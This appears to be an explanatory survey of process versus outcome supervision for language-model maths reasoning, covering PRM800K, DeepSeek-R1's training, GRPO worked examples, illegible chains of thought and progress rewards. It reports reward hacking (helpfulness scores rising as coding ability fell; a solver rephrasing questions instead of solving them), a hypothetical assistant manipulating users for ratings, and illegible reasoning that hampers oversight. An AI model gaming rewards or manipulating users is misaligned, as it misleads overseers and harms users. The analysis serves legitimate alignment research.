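Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) studied the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first released in 2023. They used a stronger base model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. They built their large models from GPT-4 before OpenAI had trained it on human feedback, and took the problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

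A single model, the generator, wrote all the solutions, one step per line. People labelled each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for instance a valid step that was a poor suggestion. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers trained on the MATH training problems and most of the test problems, and kept 500 test problems aside for evaluation.

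They mostly gave people solutions to label that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current best PRM, because a reward model learns little from obvious blunders. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions. In a later experiment with small models, choosing solutions in roughly this way gave the same benefit as about 2.6 times as many labels on randomly chosen ones.

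Human labels counted only up to the first incorrect step. Step labels therefore gave more information than an outcome label only when a solution was incorrect, by showing where the first mistake was.

### From step scores to a chosen solution

The trained PRM gives each step a probability of being correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct.

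Suppose the PRM gives each step of a ten-step solution 0.95. The product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Another solution has nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3, so its product is 0.99⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.27. The average step scores are close, at 0.95 and 0.92, but the one doubtful step makes the second product less than half the first. Multiplying the scores suits mathematics, where one wrong step usually ruins the answer. It also puts long solutions at a disadvantage, since twenty steps at 0.95 score only about 0.36.

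The researchers used these scores for best-of-n selection. The generator writes n solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. A better reward model picks a correct solution more often, but it cannot help if none of the n solutions is correct. Unlike majority voting, this method can select a correct answer that the generator reaches only occasionally, provided the reward model gives that solution the highest score.

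With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose a correct one for 78.2 per cent of the 500 test problems. The ORM did so for 72.4 per cent and majority voting for 69.6 per cent. The PRM's lead over the ORM was about 29 problems, roughly a fifth of those the ORM got wrong.

The PRM did best at every value of n, and its lead widened as n grew. A larger set of attempts is more likely to include a rare correct solution, but also more likely to include a convincing wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. With only a few attempts per question, the advantage of step grading was smaller than in the headline figures.

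The PRM also led on exam questions from outside the MATH collection. Lightman and colleagues took 234 questions from recent American mathematics contests and from Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, which secondary-school students take. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9 per cent right, the ORM 63.8 per cent and majority voting 61.3 per cent. The ORM did worse than majority voting in all three Advanced Placement subjects. In calculus it scored 68.9 per cent, against 80.0 per cent for voting and 86.7 per cent for the PRM. Each source supplied only 45 to 84 questions, so the individual results are uncertain, but the PRM scored highest on every source.

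### Changing only the supervision

To make each model as good as they could, Lightman and colleagues trained the large PRM on solutions selected for being deceptive and the large ORM on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large. Adding the PRM's solutions to the ORM's data did not improve the ORM. Still, the 5.8-point difference between the two models might be partly due to how the solutions were selected, as well as to the step labels.

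To compare them fairly, the researchers repeated the experiment with base models that had about 200 times less pretraining compute. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM in place of people. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- **Step labels:** the large PRM judged each step.
- **Whole-solution labels:** the large PRM judged only whether the solution as a whole was correct.
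- **Answer checks:** a program compared the final answer with the known one.

Reward models trained on step labels chose correct solutions most often, whatever the amount of training data. Those trained on whole-solution labels did noticeably better than those trained on answer checks. Since everything else was equal, this comparison is the best evidence in either study that step supervision produces better reward models.

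The results also help to explain the advantage. An answer check would accept the solution about Sam's bread, but a whole-solution label from a good PRM would reject it, so the gap in results between these two kinds of label reflects the harm done by right answers with wrong reasoning. The gap between whole-solution labels and step labels reflects the value of knowing where a mistake is. Lightman and colleagues considered whole-solution labels a more relevant baseline than answer checks, because models probably reach right answers by accident more often on MATH than in most subjects.

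However, a developer who has never collected step labels could not use that baseline. The large PRM was trained on 800,000 human step labels, so even its grades for whole solutions depended on earlier process supervision. For such a developer, the realistic alternative in mathematics is the answer check, which performed worst.

### Whether outcomes contain enough information

The advantage of step labels in these experiments need not mean that outcomes contain too little information to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analysed a setting in which every step has a true reward and outcome data reveal only the total for the whole attempt. A learner can search for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, fill them in, and then proceed as if someone had graded every step. When the learner uses these estimated rewards to predict how well some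 strategy will do, its error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps and n is the number of recorded attempts. |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how poorly the recorded attempts cover what the strategy does, so it is large if the strategy often takes steps that are rare in the data.

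Jia and colleagues showed that it is enough for the data to cover the individual steps. Earlier analyses had suggested that the data must cover whole sequences of steps, which can be exponentially harder. Jia and colleagues concluded that any gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms in use rather than a basic shortage of information.

The result still allows a large difference in practice. To keep this bound constant, n has to grow with the cube of H, so solutions ten times as long could need a thousand times as many attempts. The proof also assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards. If the step rewards are an annotator's marks for sound reasoning, the problem about Sam's bread violates this assumption, because the solution earns full marks for the answer despite its faulty steps. An ORM can still learn from other problems that such steps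 usually lead to wrong answers, but it could not learn this in a task where a bad step reliably improves the result.

### The "negative alignment tax"

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the MATH study, warned that pressure to deploy the most capable model can discourage developers from adopting a method with an alignment tax. It argued that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", because the safer method also performed better. Developers who cared only about performance would therefore still have a reason to adopt it.

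According to OpenAI, process supervision benefits safety because it directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward reasoning that nobody would approve of.

In the terms used by Jan Leike, a co-author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, only the performance tax was negative. The development tax was positive because people had to label the solution steps. The paper reports 1,085,590 of these labels before filtering, whereas a program could label the ORM's data.

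Lightman and colleagues argued that this difference in human effort arises partly because programs can check final answers in mathematics. Where no program can do so, a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so marking the first mistake takes about as much work as judging the outcome. This argument is persuasive for tasks whose result is itself a piece of reasoning. It is weaker when the result can be observed directly, such as whether a machine works, because people can then judge the outcome without following the reasoning.

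### Choosing solutions and training the solver

The evidence for a negative tax comes from choosing among finished solutions. OpenAI's announcement describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but the researchers trained only the reward models that judged solutions. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and chose to leave reinforcement learning for later. A LessWrong post with the same title as the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, pointed out that the experiments concerned capability and did not test the method's use for safety.

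A PRM that is excellent at choosing solutions might still be a poor source of rewards for training. In best-of-n selection, a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly does damage only on that problem. In reinforcement learning, the solver trains on whatever scores well, so it can learn to repeat the same kind of misleading step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as denser than outcome rewards but harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

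DeepMind's study trained solvers with a PRM's choices and found no advantage over using an ORM. After imitation training, solvers that practised with the PRM got 12.9 per cent of answers wrong, and those that practised with the ORM got 12.7 per cent wrong, when a reward model chose among several solutions. When each solver wrote only one solution, the figures were 34.4 and 31.2 per cent. The PRM's small training set may explain this. Later attempts to reward steps had mixed results. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports gains for a small mathematics model and *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports gains for data-analysis agents, but DeepSeek decided against PRMs for its R1 model.

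Choosing between unfinished solutions is a different task again, because a correct step may not lead to the right answer. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) proved that a scorer trained on outcomes, if it fits its data as well as possible, estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. A PRM estimates only whether the steps so far are correct. Yu and colleagues therefore argued that outcome supervision is both cheaper and better for guiding a search step by step. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 84.7 per cent of GSM8K problems.

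An earlier result from Uesato and colleagues fits this argument poorly. When they selected the best candidate at every step instead of choosing among finished solutions, errors rose by about 1 per cent with the PRM and 3 per cent with the ORM. They attributed this mainly to a lack of variety, because all the candidates for a step often contained the same mistake. Which reward model works better in a step-by-step search may thus depend on how the solver generates its candidates.

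### How far mathematics can stand for other work

Both studies used problems with clear steps and known answers. A PRM may not transfer even within mathematics. On *PROCESSBENCH*, existing PRMs generally failed to transfer to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They did worse than both general language models asked to criticise each step and a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, consider it an open question whether what models learn from process supervision in mathematics will help them find errors in medicine, law, language or biology, where reasoning is less orderly and people disagree more about what counts as a mistake. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists verifiers trained on mathematics among the methods that improve only a narrow skill, but suggests that developers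 could train similar verifiers for other tasks, such as instructions for biological experiments.

Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of supervision to differ more outside mathematics. A wrong step in a sum usually spoils the answer, so training for right answers also encourages sound steps. In other tasks, a step that people would reject can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into giving it higher satisfaction ratings. Process supervision that prevented the manipulation would lower the ratings, and this would count as a performance tax even if the users were no worse off.

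The time it takes to judge steps also varies from task to task. A person has to read a whole book to judge a summary of it, but can judge a summary of one passage in minutes. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise books by supervising its summaries of passages. Uesato and colleagues cite that project as a case where outcome supervision would have been prohibitively expensive.

Uesato and colleagues give computer chip design as an example of a task where results are easier to grade than steps. A program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, and a model can improve its layouts from those measurements alone. Grading the model's individual design decisions would take detailed expert knowledge. They concluded that process-based methods can compete in general only if people come to understand such tasks better, whether through training, expert advice or help from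 other AI systems.

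## DeepSeek-R1: rewarding only the answer, and what happened to the reasoning

Lightman and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work, and in DeepMind's small trial of it, grading steps worked no better than grading answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, without step grading. The paper covers two models built from the same base model. R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and correct layout. It became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek then built R1, a model meant for users, and trained it to reason more readably.

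### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), their later Nature article, adds in its supplement that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them.

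A short template instructed the model to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. Programs gave two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the final answer with the known one in mathematics, or ran the model's code against test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that this reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

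DeepSeek turned these rewards into training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of G attempts at each question, and an attempt with reward r_i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards are spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change an attempt's probability, and it applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference model.

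Suppose the model writes four attempts, all correctly formatted, and only the first has the right answer. The format reward adds the same amount to each, so it cancels out. The accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three attempts had been correct, each would have received only 0.58, so a lone success gets three times the advantage of one among three. If all four succeed or all four fail, their rewards are equal and the model can't learn from comparing them.

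The method therefore works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on competition mathematics and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

GRPO gives each attempt a single advantage, which applies to all of its text. When an attempt ends in the right answer, training reinforces its sound steps along with any mistakes that cancelled out and any stray words in another language. The drift penalty did little to prevent this, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty could slow the model's drift from ordinary language, but it didn't limit how far the model could drift in total.

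A more common algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt, much as the scorer built by Yu and colleagues does. DeepSeek's researchers argued that this prediction is especially difficult with long chains of thought, since a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. The second model is usually about as large as the one being trained. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was that it needed fewer computing resources.

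### What the model gained

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American competition for strong secondary-school students. In the January 2025 version of the report, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which follows the Nature article, gives a final figure of 77.9 per cent. Longer training may explain the difference. The revised version reports that accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and that training continued to step 10,400. In both versions, taking the most common of many answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. Human contestants averaged 37.8 per cent.

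The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. DeepSeek's researchers counted words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after about step 8,000. In one published example, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots and starts checking its work from the beginning.

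These habits resemble those of OpenAI's correctness-only baseline, whose accuracy eventually collapsed when its solutions became too long for the space allowed. R1-Zero was trained on harder problems with far more space for its solutions, and its accuracy was still rising late in training.

The result influenced other developers' work. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential" among people working on reinforcement learning for language models.

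### The case against process reward models

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs), and Guo and colleagues list them among their unsuccessful attempts. They give three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labelling may be unreliable, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned reward model invites reward hacking, in which the system being trained finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Retraining the reward model takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

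The DeepSeek team agreed that a process reward model (PRM) is good at ranking finished solutions and can help guide a search, which fits OpenAI's results. But they judged its benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computing. They published no scores from their PRM trials and warned that their failure did not prove the method unworkable.

Any supervision that grades reasoning piece by piece faces the difficulty of defining a step. OpenAI avoided it by having its generator write one step per line, which suits a tidy derivation. But R1-Zero's reasoning includes false starts that the model later abandons. Under DeepMind's labelling rule, a chain of thought that contains an error and later corrects it would get no credit for the correction. A grader of such reasoning has to decide whether an error still affects the conclusion, which is not always clear when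 the error appears. Grading the chain of thought as a whole would avoid this problem but would not show where a mistake is.

Any process supervision on the scale of R1-Zero's training needs an automatic grader, because people could not have graded its reasoning steps as it trained. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over the full run, while OpenAI's step labels covered only 75,000 solutions. Automatic labels were unreliable because of weaknesses in the models available at the time, and better graders would reduce this problem.

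Reward hacking affects every kind of learned grader, including those that ignore the reasoning. In DeepSeek's own example, a reward model scored how helpful the final response was. As training went on, the scores it gave rose while the trained model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used reward models based on human preferences for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero avoided the problem because programs checked its answers. A program that could check each step reliably would offer similar protection, but few kinds of reasoning can be checked this way.

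R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can reach a high level of mathematical ability without being rewarded for its reasoning steps. DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with the same model trained using a good step grader, so we can't tell from this result how well that would have worked.

### Mixed languages and untidy reasoning

R1-Zero's chains of thought often switched between English and Chinese and lacked the formatting that would help a reader find the answer. DeepSeek thought the switching might come from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. Language switching is a milder failure than the loss of meaning in OpenAI's baseline, because a bilingual reader can still follow the argument. Keeping to one language would make the reasoning easier to read, but not necessarily correct.

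To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, a stage it called a cold start. Some of the examples were R1-Zero outputs in a more readable format, and human annotators refined the results.

DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning with an additional reward for language consistency, equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target is English and 180 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this directly to the reward for the answer.

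GRPO can give the new language reward a large effect, even though a correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one on these scales. If all four attempts at an easy question are correct and correctly formatted, but three are entirely in English and the fourth scores 0.9 for language, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. A single wrong answer among three correct ones would get the same advantage. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a small difference in reward can count as much as a large one when nothing else separates the attempts.

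After this stage, DeepSeek used the model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples. It kept only the correct ones and removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It retrained the base model on these and about 200,000 other samples, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning.

Training also put some direct pressure on R1's chain of thought to look acceptable, so its readable text is not an example of reasoning free from such pressure. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward covered the reasoning too.

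### The price of readable reasoning

The revised report gives scores for R1-Zero and for each stage of R1.

| Accuracy (per cent) | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | After first reinforcement learning | After retraining on filtered samples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
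| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The cold-start model scored almost 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but the gap can't be attributed to readability alone because the cold-start model had not yet had any reinforcement learning. It was the base model after training on a few thousand examples, and Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker reasoning to the small number of examples.

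A fairer comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning, when R1 had been trained with both readable examples and the language reward. At that stage, R1 was 3.9 points behind R1-Zero on AIME, 5.1 behind on GPQA Diamond and 14.2 behind on the Chinese competition, but 13.5 points ahead in programming. These results give only mixed support to DeepSeek's suspicion that human patterns of reasoning hold a model back.

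Even the finished R1 scored below R1-Zero, by 9.3 points on the Chinese competition and 4.3 points on graduate-level science. AIME scores alone don't show this. Neither gap cleanly measures the capability lost by making reasoning legible, because the two models were trained differently. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU hours and R1's about 41,000, not counting the work of creating R1's training examples. Late in its training, R1-Zero could also write twice as much per attempt as R1 could in its first round of reinforcement learning. But R1 benefited from examples drawn from R1-Zero.

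Filtering out unreadable reasoning did no obvious harm. After DeepSeek removed mixed-language and untidy chains of thought and retrained the model, scores rose on four of the five tests and fell by half a point on the fifth. For the retraining, DeepSeek also removed wrong answers and added other material, so the gains can't be attributed to the filter.

DeepSeek ran one controlled test of the language reward and found a "slight degradation" in performance. The main report mentions this result while describing how DeepSeek trained the large model, but according to the Nature supplement, the test used a model with only seven billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training an open model on R1's outputs. The researchers trained this smaller model with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps.

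The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. AIME scores were about the same in both runs, and LiveCodeBench scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek published these results only as curves. The AIME chart runs from about 45 to 62 per cent and the LiveCodeBench chart from about 38 to 50 per cent, so if "slight" is accurate, the loss in programming is at most a few points.

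That is a small loss in capability, but the requirement is narrow. The language reward counts words whether or not they make sense, so a page of English nonsense would earn the full reward. Requiring that a weaker reader be able to find errors in the reasoning might reduce capability much more. The test also used a seven-billion-parameter model, so it cannot establish the loss for a model almost a hundred times its size.

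DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable output. Readable reasoning was also commercially useful for training smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's samples scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored only 47.0 per cent when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Evidently, a smaller model could learn much of what R1 had learned from text that DeepSeek had filtered for readability.

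### Does unreadable text do useful work?

If a model reasons better in text that nobody can read, requiring readable text will reduce its capability. Arun Jose investigated this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). He tested ten reasoning models (R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six of Anthropic's Claude models) and four others for comparison. He used questions from GPQA Diamond and removed the answer options to make them harder.

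OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. Text that scored 3 was condensed but understandable. A passage from R1 about a chemical reaction scored 5, and had the name of the composer Sibelius in the middle of a molecule's name. Text that scored 7 or 8 ran together words from several languages without grammar, but still contained relevant terms.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes produced illegible chains of thought, then returned to ordinary language for the answer. Legibility tended to fall as the reasoning went on, and it was lower on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with R1 but almost never wrote this way, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused the illegibility.

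Jose then tested whether QwQ was using the illegible text. He cut each chain of thought where it began to score 6 or more, gave the legible part back to the model and made it answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36 per cent. In another test, he collected 100 answers to each question and checked whether the legibility of the reasoning correlated with the correctness of the answer. QwQ did better with illegible reasoning on some questions and with legible reasoning on others, but the average correlation was close to zero (0.061).

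These findings are compatible because the cut shows what happens when a model loses part of its working, while the repeated answers show whether attempts with illegible working do better than legible attempts at the same question. Someone who takes notes in a private shorthand will do worse if half the notes disappear, even if ordinary handwriting would have served just as well. Jose concluded that illegible text probably helped the model but was not generally a better way to reason, so training models to stay legible need not reduce their capability much.

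GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt, which could explain how useless-looking text becomes part of a model's working. If odd words happen to appear in successful attempts, training makes them more likely. The model may then rely on them as cues for its next step, even though they contain no information a reader could recover and plain words could have worked as well. Jose considered this more plausible than a hidden code, because an efficient code should have made the illegible attempts more accurate.

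The evidence from the cut is weaker than the 36 per cent figure makes it look. Cutting at the first illegible passage removes everything after it, including any readable reasoning and perhaps the conclusion. A model forced to answer halfway through a legible chain of thought would also make more mistakes. A better test would also cut legible chains at similar points and compare the losses in accuracy.

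### The same model on another host

A larger problem concerns R1, which Jose ran through a commercial host because the full model is too big for most researchers to run themselves. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code, grader and 100 questions, but a different host.

The reasoning became far easier to read. The average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, and the share of chains scoring 7 or more fell from 20.3 per cent to zero. The share of correct answers also rose, from 36.6 to 40.5 per cent, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3 to 28.8 per cent. On questions where the original chains had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, the share of wrong answers fell from 78 to 48 per cent.

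The original host had most likely set the model up badly, which damaged both its reasoning and its answers. Nostalgebraist could not compare either host with DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offered R1. But a faulty setup is much more likely to harm a model than improve it, so the more accurate version is probably closer to the one DeepSeek trained.

In a reply to the post, Jose called the evidence "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper had not properly supported some of its claims. He thought the results for QwQ might depend less on the host, but he was not confident. He also pointed out that text can help a model reach an answer even when more legible reasoning would have helped it more. Nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the illegible text gave no advantage over legible reasoning the model could have written.

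The grader is another source of doubt. Jose had heard that GPT-4o gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. The LessWrong post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and detecting it with a language model. It reports that different graders disagreed, and suggests that they may have been marking down Chinese words even where these made sense in context. If so, a high score could simply mean that the model had mixed languages, as R1-Zero did. The test that Roytburg and colleagues ran with small models avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether the stronger model could have reasoned as well in plainer text.

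Researchers have also seen illegible reasoning in OpenAI's own models, so faulty hosting is not the only cause. One published sample from o3 repeats "disclaim" and "overshadow" in sentences with no clear meaning. The Claude models in Jose's test, by contrast, were capable and legible. He took this as a sign that models can reason legibly without losing much capability, but noted that Anthropic may have used less reinforcement learning for long reasoning than other companies did.

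A direct test would require the model to reason legibly and measure the change in accuracy. Nostalgebraist suggests doing this by generating several attempts, discarding those the grader marks as illegible and scoring the rest. QwQ's near-zero correlation implies that it would lose little accuracy under this rule, provided the grader is measuring legibility.

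## Step rewards in reinforcement learning and for written proofs

DeepSeek left process reward models (PRMs) out of R1's training, although its researchers had seen them help a year earlier. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, the algorithm later used to train R1, and tested it with both outcome and process supervision. With process supervision, the solver itself learned from step rewards, which earlier researchers had tried only on a small scale.

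### One algorithm with two kinds of reward

With outcome supervision, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. With process supervision, a PRM first scores each step of every attempt in the group. The algorithm puts these scores on a common scale and gives each token the sum of the scaled scores from its own step to the end of the attempt:

A_{i,t} = Σ_j (r_{i,j} − mean(R)) / std(R),

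where r_{i,j} is the PRM's score for step j of attempt i and R is the set of all step scores in the group. The sum covers every step that ends at or after token t.

Suppose a group has two attempts of two steps each. The PRM scores the first attempt's steps 0.8 and 0.9, and the second's 0.8 and 0.1. The four scores have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the scaled scores are 0.47 and 0.78 for the first attempt and 0.47 and −1.72 for the second. In the first attempt, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 1.25 and tokens in the second step get 0.78. In the second attempt, they get −1.25 and −1.72. If only the first attempt had the right answer, outcome supervision would have given every token in it an advantage of 1 and every token in the second attempt −1.

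The two opening steps had the same score, but training makes one more likely and the other less likely because of the steps that followed. The formula therefore penalises the faulty step most, but it also penalises the sound step before it. Adding up scores also favours attempts with many good steps, because splitting one good step into two adds another positive term for the tokens before it.

Shao and colleagues compared the two methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Process supervision did better on two benchmarks, but they published the results only as curves. A later paper, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), puts the usual gain from automatically labelled PRMs at 1 to 2 per cent, citing Shao and colleagues.

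### Step labels made by sampling

The researchers in that experiment labeled steps for the PRM without human graders, using Math-Shepherd, a method that needs only problems with known answers. A model writes a solution, and a program cuts it off after a given step. A model then finishes the solution several times from that point, and the program compares each final answer with the known one. The share of right answers is the step's label.

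If six of eight continuations succeed after the third step and two of eight succeed after the fourth, the third step gets a label of 0.75 and the fourth 0.25. The fourth step probably contains a mistake, though eight continuations give only a rough estimate. When the true chance of success is one half, a label based on eight continuations is typically off by about 0.18. Labelling ten steps this way takes 80 continuations but no human labour.

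Other methods vary this approach. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a verifier to predict the percentages directly, whereas human step labels are either 0 or 1. *AutoPSV* (2024) starts with a model trained on outcomes, tracks how that model's confidence in a right answer changes after each step, and treats a large enough drop as the first error.

Human labels can also be wrong, even when trained annotators make them. Shao and colleagues mention an estimate that about 20 per cent of the annotations in OpenAI's PRM800K are incorrect. But those annotators were trying to judge whether each step was correct, whereas a sampled label estimates how often a model reaches the right answer from that point, using no outside information except the answer.

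These labels are an outcome signal spread over the steps, although developers call the method process supervision. A correct step can get a low label if it leads into a difficult line of argument, and a mistake can get a high one if the model usually repairs it. Readability doesn't affect the label either, so a garbled phrase scores the same as a plain sentence if it helps the sampling model as much. Training on such labels therefore doesn't ensure that a person could check the steps.

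### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argued that a step reward should help the solver find right answers, and that earlier researchers were mistaken to aim for correct steps. In their view, a solver may need repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution.

They therefore rewarded each step for the change it makes in the chance of success. In the example above, the fourth step would earn −0.5. The chance of success alone is a poor guide to a step's value because it also depends on the position before the step. In one illustration, one step lowers the chance by 0.05 from a strong position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. A search that ranks unfinished solutions by chance of success keeps the solution with the first step and discards the one with the second.

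The measurement has to use a different model from the one in training. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm already estimates how much each step improves the solver's own chance of success, so adding that estimate as a reward changes nothing. The other model must also be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong model will usually solve the problem whichever step came before, and a very weak one will usually fail, so the measured progress is close to zero in both cases.

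The simplest way to get a somewhat stronger model is to let the same model make K attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. If a step lowers q from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of success falls by 0.2 with one attempt. With four attempts it falls by 0.42, from 0.76 to 0.34, but with 32 it falls only from almost 1 to 0.97. In search experiments with a two-billion-parameter model, Setlur and colleagues found that best-of-4 worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

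They trained Gemma models of two and nine billion parameters on competition mathematics, adding progress rewards to the reward for the answer. Accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher than with training on outcomes alone, and the models needed between a sixth and a fifth as many samples. When they used the same scores to guide a search, accuracy was more than 8 per cent higher than when an outcome reward model chose among finished solutions, and the search was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The sample figures cover only the solver's training, not the continuations needed to build the scorer.

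With a guided search over 16 or 32 candidates, the model trained on progress also solved many problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. In *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, reinforcement learning made right answers more frequent but did not raise the share of problems that a seven-billion-parameter model could solve at least once in many attempts. The difference is probably because training on progress rewards a good opening even when the attempt fails, while outcome supervision penalises every step of a failed attempt.

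The original two-billion-parameter model worked best for measuring progress, even when the solver had nine billion parameters. So the solver earned rewards for steps that helped a weaker model succeed. The later experiment by Lee and colleagues was similar in that a smaller model had to finish a larger one's reasoning. Both experiments improved accuracy, but neither tested whether the weaker model or a person could tell a sound step from a faulty one.

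### What theory predicts about step rewards

Unlike the chances of success themselves, the progress made at each step adds up to a total that depends only on the starting chance and whether the final answer is right. Suppose a solver starts a problem with a 0.5 chance of success, and its three steps change that to 0.75, 0.25 and 1. The changes are +0.25, −0.5 and +0.75, which add up to 0.5. The total would also be 0.5 for any other route to the right answer, and −0.5 for any route to a wrong one. Exact progress rewards therefore rank finished solutions just as an answer check does, but they provide information earlier.

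If the reward for each step is the chance of success itself, the same solution earns 0.75 + 0.25 + 1 = 2. Restating the question after the first step would earn another 0.75 without making any progress. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a solver with a strong model's chance of success, the solver learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

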